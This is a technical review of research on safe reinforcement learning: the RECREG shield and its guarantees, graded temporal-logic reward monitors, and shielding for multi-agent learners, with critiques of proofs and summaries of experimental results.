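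Their safety theorem states that the total risk is at most p if the step limits sum to at most p and the backup policy's risk at the start is below p. The proof appears to omit the risk from the backup policy's actions before the shield first approves an action. Suppose p is 5%, a run has ten steps with a limit of 0.5% each, and the first step carries an unavoidable 4% risk. The backup policy takes the first step, and the shield could then approve nine actions with almost 0.5% risk each, for a total of about 8%. The total always stays below 2p, and subtracting the backup policy's starting risk from p before setting the step limits would keep it to at most p.

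RECREG has three modes for different levels of knowledge:

- In exact mode, someone supplies the transition probabilities, and the shield works from the start of training.
- In model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities from its own experience and computes the risk from them.
- In model-free mode, the agent learns the risk of each action directly, without estimating the probabilities.

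The second and third modes look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that any action whose eventual risk is too high already has too high a risk within that horizon, as when a car can no longer brake in time.

The guarantee for model-based mode requires the agent to visit each state and action a number of times proportional to the number of states and to (H/ε)², where H is the horizon and ε is the permitted estimation error. With the settings for a small Pacman game, H = 20 and ε = 0.0005, the squared factor alone is 1.6 billion. At the speed of about 250 steps per second that Goodall and Belardinelli report for this game, that many visits to a single state would take over two months. In model-free mode, the theorem guarantees safety only once learning has converged.

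### Why blocked actions are worth zero

RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero, so the agent expects no further reward after proposing one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the task policy then converges to the best policy under the step limits, as long as rewards are never negative. Zero is then the lowest possible value, so a blocked action can never have a higher value than an allowed one.

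With negative rewards, the zero assigned to a blocked action could make it look better than every allowed one. The agent would then keep proposing it and leave the decision to the backup policy, which ignores reward. The agent would also overvalue earlier states, because it judges a state by the best action available there.

Media streaming, one of the paper's own tests, has negative rewards. A buffer holds data packets, and one packet leaves at each step with probability 0.7. The agent can choose a slow action, which adds a packet with probability 0.1, or a fast action, which adds one with probability 0.9. Each fast action gives a reward of −1, and the buffer must never run empty. (The 2025 paper instead penalised an empty buffer and set a safety limit on fast actions.) When the buffer is nearly empty and the shield blocks the slow action, the slow action has a value of zero and the fast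 one has a negative value, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing the slow one.

Goodall and Belardinelli don't explain how this test fits their condition. The mismatch may do little harm here, because there are only two actions and the backup policy substitutes the fast one, which the agent needs. Adding 1 to every reward would also solve the problem. All runs last 40 steps, so this would raise every policy's undiscounted return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

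### How RECREG compares

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG in exact mode with probabilistic shielding on four tasks. The safety figures give the share of runs without a violation.

| Task | Safety target | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | Probabilistic shielding: return | Probabilistic shielding: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
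| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb, 22-state automaton | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG had the higher return in all four. In theory, probabilistic shielding should do at least as well, because its shield allows every safe policy, while RECREG's rules some out. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute probabilistic shielding's lower returns to its extra budget choices, which grow with the number of actions and possible next states and make learning harder. The two methods also used different learning algorithms. RECREG stored a value for each state and action in a table, while probabilistic shielding trained a neural network with PPO.

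Each method missed its target once, RECREG with 0.951 against 0.96 and probabilistic shielding with 0.985 against 0.99. Both shortfalls are within one standard error, so chance could explain them. RECREG's may also come from its running budget, which starts at p and shrinks at each step only by the risk of an immediate violation. Goodall and Belardinelli describe this budget because they find equal step limits too cautious. In the earlier example, the action carries no immediate risk, so the whole 0.05 remains in the safe branch, where probabilistic shielding leaves 0.022. The total risk could then reach 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. The safety theorem doesn't cover this scheme, because limits that start at p and stay above zero sum to more than p.

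When the dynamics were unknown, RECREG met its targets in several small tasks but did less well in Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states. The model-free version was safe in 89% of runs, short of the 99% target. The model-based version was safe in 98% but hardly ever collected the food, and its return was 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the model-free version.

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli combined RECREG with the DreamerV3 world model and compared it with AMBS over five random seeds. AMBS differs mainly in simulating futures under the task policy instead of the backup policy. Under the 30-step diver rule, RECREG had an average return of 2,700 and 2.5 violations per 10,000 steps, compared with 2,480 and 2.0 for AMBS. Under a second rule about divers, oxygen and enemies, RECREG had a return of 3,140 and 4.4 violations, compared with 2,350 and 4.2 for AMBS. The differences in violations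 under both rules and the difference in return under the first rule are within the margin of error.

Both shields greatly reduced violations of the diver rule, which plain DreamerV3 broke 17.9 times per 10,000 steps. But in these runs RECREG used a fixed risk limit of 1% at every step. An episode can last 27,000 steps, so the step limits do not sum to a meaningful total. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that choosing the limit freely gives up the formal guarantee.

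## Temporal-logic rewards and learning with several agents

Belardinelli's group uses temporal logic to describe what an agent should achieve, as well as what it must not do. An algorithm then turns the description into a reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives formulas degrees of truth, so that the agent receives some reward for partial progress. If the reward came only once the formula was true, an agent with a task such as "eventually reach the goal" would receive nothing until it first got there by luck, which can take very long.

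### Rewards from graded formulas

Each basic fact has a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the logical operators combine these values:

- "Not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ and ψ" is the lower of the two values, and "φ or ψ" the higher.
- Fφ ("eventually φ") is the highest value φ has had so far.
- Gφ ("always φ") is the lowest value φ has had so far.

A reward monitor computes these values while the agent acts. It resembles a safety automaton but also has registers, which store numbers such as the lowest value so far. An algorithm builds the monitor from the formula piece by piece, and the number of states grows only in proportion to the formula's length. At every step, the monitor gives the agent a reward equal to the formula's current value multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses.

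In Cartpole, a standard test, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. Adalat and Belardinelli add a goal at position 2 and use two formulas. G(balanced) has weight 4, and the value of "balanced" falls from 1 when the pole is vertical to 0 when it leans by 0.209 radians, about 12 degrees. F(G(reach_goal)) has weight 2 and is satisfied when the cart reaches the goal and stays there. The value of "reach_goal" is the cart's position divided by 2. The monitor treats the current step as the last one, so the value of "eventually always reach_goal" is the current value of "reach_goal".

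Suppose the cart is at position 1 and the pole's largest lean so far is 6 degrees. The reward is 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and moving the cart to 1.5 raises it to 3.5. A true-or-false monitor would give 4 for balance at either position and nothing for the goal until the cart was within 0.1 of it, so the agent could not tell from the reward which way to move.

Adalat and Belardinelli prove that an agent needs no further memory if it observes both the environment's state and the monitor's. Their definition of this combined state appears to leave out the register values. The proof seems to need those values, because the reward still available for balance depends on the worst lean so far.

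When the agent breaks a safety formula, the monitor replaces all other rewards with zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode. This is harsher than an ordinary penalty, but the monitor can't block actions, so it encourages safe behaviour without enforcing it.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and hand-written rewards in 12 environments. They measured task completion at the end of each episode, using a score hidden from the agent, and averaged it over all of training. The table shows six of the 12 environments.

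| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Cartpole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, all but Frozen Lake. The improvement was large in Acrobot and Pendulum but under three percentage points in six others. Distance to the goal is a natural measure of progress in grid worlds, but it ignores obstacles and can lead the agent into dead ends.

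The 90-point gap on Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, may also overstate the benefit of grading. The graded version had an extra formula that rewarded upward speed, and its weight for reaching the target was 50 instead of 10.

The hand-written reward was still the best of the three in nine environments, sometimes with the help of information the agent doesn't observe. With the monitors, the designer doesn't have to write a whole reward function but still has to find a good measure of progress for each basic fact, and the results depend heavily on that measure.

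### Tasks for two agents

León and Belardinelli gave temporal-logic tasks to several agents at once in an earlier paper, *Extended Markov Games to Learn Multiple Tasks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They start from the Markov game, an extension of the MDP in which all agents act simultaneously, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward. The extended game adds automata to the state, like RECREG, but here the automata track progress on the tasks. They prove that optimal policies for the extended game are also optimal for the original tasks, whose rewards depend on history.

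They tested the idea with two agents in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. To make shears, for example, the agents had to collect wood and iron and then use a workbench. They lost a point for every step without progress and gained one for finishing. Pairs earned more than a single agent, typically because one fetched the material while the other waited at the tool.

With one of the two algorithms, the agents later lost some of this teamwork. The algorithm kept updating the policies for tasks the agents were not practising, using experience in which they no longer interfered with each other. Some agents then went back to acting as if they were alone, and performance dropped. The method has no mechanism for blocking unsafe actions.

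### Why several learners are harder to keep safe

For one agent, the other agents are part of an environment that changes as they learn. An action that was safe beside an untrained partner may be dangerous beside a trained one, and a learned model of the environment can go out of date for the same reason. The agents' behaviour may not even stabilise. FMAI lists a doctoral thesis on that question by Aamal Hussain, who graduated in 2024.

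The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of agents. In a flag-collecting game that Belardinelli and his colleagues used, one agent has about 15,000 states and three agents have about 820 million.

Whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what another does at the same moment. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) give an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. One can picture two robots at a narrow doorway, where 1 means "go" and 0 means "wait". If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait forever.

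### Checking a joint plan in a smaller model

El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, deal with the number of states by checking a plan for the whole team in a smaller model. In their game, three agents collect six flags in a building and head for a goal area while cameras watch some of the doorways. At one doorway, for example, an agent has an 18% chance of being caught if it crosses in full view, 12% in partial view and 6% when hidden.

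The abstraction first groups all states in which the same basic facts hold, then splits a group whenever one of its states allows a transition that another can't match. It also replaces single moves with options, which are sequences of moves that run until some condition holds. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that the small model and the full game satisfy the same formulas in a restricted probabilistic temporal logic. This logic can express a limit on the chance that an agent is ever caught, but not on the chance that it is caught within 30 steps. Building the model requires knowing the room layout and upper and lower bounds on the detection probabilities.

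The method then generates joint plans, which assign options to all three agents, and passes them to Storm, a model checker that computes the probability that a formula holds. Storm checks the safety limits with the highest detection probabilities and the performance targets with the lowest. The method discards any plan that fails. In the experiment, only one of 1,000 plans passed.

The agents then learn the individual moves that carry out the chosen plan. If an agent proposes a move that departs from the plan, the shield blocks it. The agent stays where it is and loses a point.

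The table shows each agent's probability of being caught. The last two columns come from agents that acted at random.

| Agent | Limit | Storm, worst case | After training | Random, with shield | Random, without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 29.7% | 11.8% | 10.4% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 30% | 17.6% | 5.2% | 7.4% | 51.9% |

The random agents are the best evidence for the shield, since they stayed within the limits without having learned anything. The trained team collected an average reward of 7.70, close to the 7.80 that Storm computed for the plan in the best case. When El Mqirmi and colleagues trained agents on the same plan without the shield, the final results were similar, but at least one agent departed from the plan in 61% of training episodes, though cameras did not necessarily catch an agent in each of those episodes.

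Agents trained without a plan or a shield also stayed within the safety limits, mainly because they didn't try to collect all the flags. One of them never reached the goal.

El Mqirmi and colleagues turn the shield off after training, because by then the agents should have learned to avoid the moves it blocks. The tests support this, but without the shield, the guarantee depends on the neural networks never departing from the plan, which the proof doesn't establish. The method is also weak at finding plans, because it generates them blindly. This has a success rate of one in a thousand for three agents, so it is unlikely to work for much larger teams.

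### Shields that rely on promises

According to Adalat and colleagues, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of shields for several agents. It appeared in the same conference proceedings as El Mqirmi's paper. Researchers have since developed two main forms of shield. A central shield checks all the agents' actions together, so it can let either robot through the doorway, but it requires coordination at every step. Separate shields give each agent its own list of permitted actions and need no such coordination.

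With separate shields, the lists are hard to draw up. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) start from one joint action known to be safe and add actions to each agent's list as long as every combination stays safe. At the doorway, this would let one robot go and make the other wait, but it might favour the wrong robot. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) put the agents in a fixed order and let each one rely on guarantees only from those before it.

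Adalat and colleagues drop the fixed order. Their method gives each agent a promise in temporal logic, and the set of promises, called a contract, must imply the safety rule for the whole team. For example, if robot 2 promises always to wait, robot 1 may go.

To certify a contract, an algorithm combines a model of the environment with one safety automaton per promise. It then removes dangerous states, as in the water tank example, but keeps a state only if each agent can be given a list of actions such that every combination of choices from the lists leads to another state it keeps. The agents' promises may depend on one another, because the algorithm checks them all at once. Adalat and colleagues prove that agents who keep to their lists never break the team's rule.

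The algorithm certifies many contracts before training. During training, a selector tries them and favours those with the highest recent team reward, so it could learn which robot should go first. It switches only between episodes and only among certified contracts, so a poor choice lowers the reward but doesn't compromise safety. If some contract in the collection allows the best safe policy, the agents can in principle reach that policy, but Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the selector will find the contract.

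In Pressure Plate, one of their six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Once the runner enters a doorway, it must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The holders could walk away, so a shield without contracts keeps the runner out of the doorways altogether. A contract in which the holders promise to stay on their plates lets the runner go through.

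Separate shields without contracts could enforce the chosen rule in only three of the six environments. In those three, agents with contract shields earned more reward, close to that of a centrally controlled team. The number of certified contracts ranged from one of the two considered in Pressure Plate to 390 of 4,097 in a foraging game.

The tests involved only two or three learning agents, with three runs per setting. The method also needs a finite model that includes every transition relevant to the rule. It allows no risk, whereas El Mqirmi and colleagues could set a different probability limit for each agent.

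### Software and unfinished work

The group's software library, *MASA-Safe-RL* (MASA stands for "Multi and Single Agent"), offers a common interface to environments and safety constraints. The constraints include limits on expected cost, limits on the probability of a violation, and temporal-logic safety rules. Its developers say the library is at a very early stage, with a set of basic algorithms that store their values in tables. Goodall and Belardinelli used it for their single-agent RECREG experiments. The code for contract shielding, which FMAI lists as a separate tool, is a more concrete resource for learning with several agents.

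The group's published work on enforcing safety among several learners consists mainly of the 2021 abstraction method and the 2026 contract method. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), a smaller Imperial project, covers two agents that do not interact. Its author thanks Belardinelli for his support.

Much of the research beyond these papers is still to be done. FMAI lists formal safety guarantees for single and multiple agents as a research focus, and Adalat's doctoral project on safe multi-agent learning began in 2025. The contract paper is an early result in that area. Adalat and colleagues leave promises that hold only with a given probability to future work.
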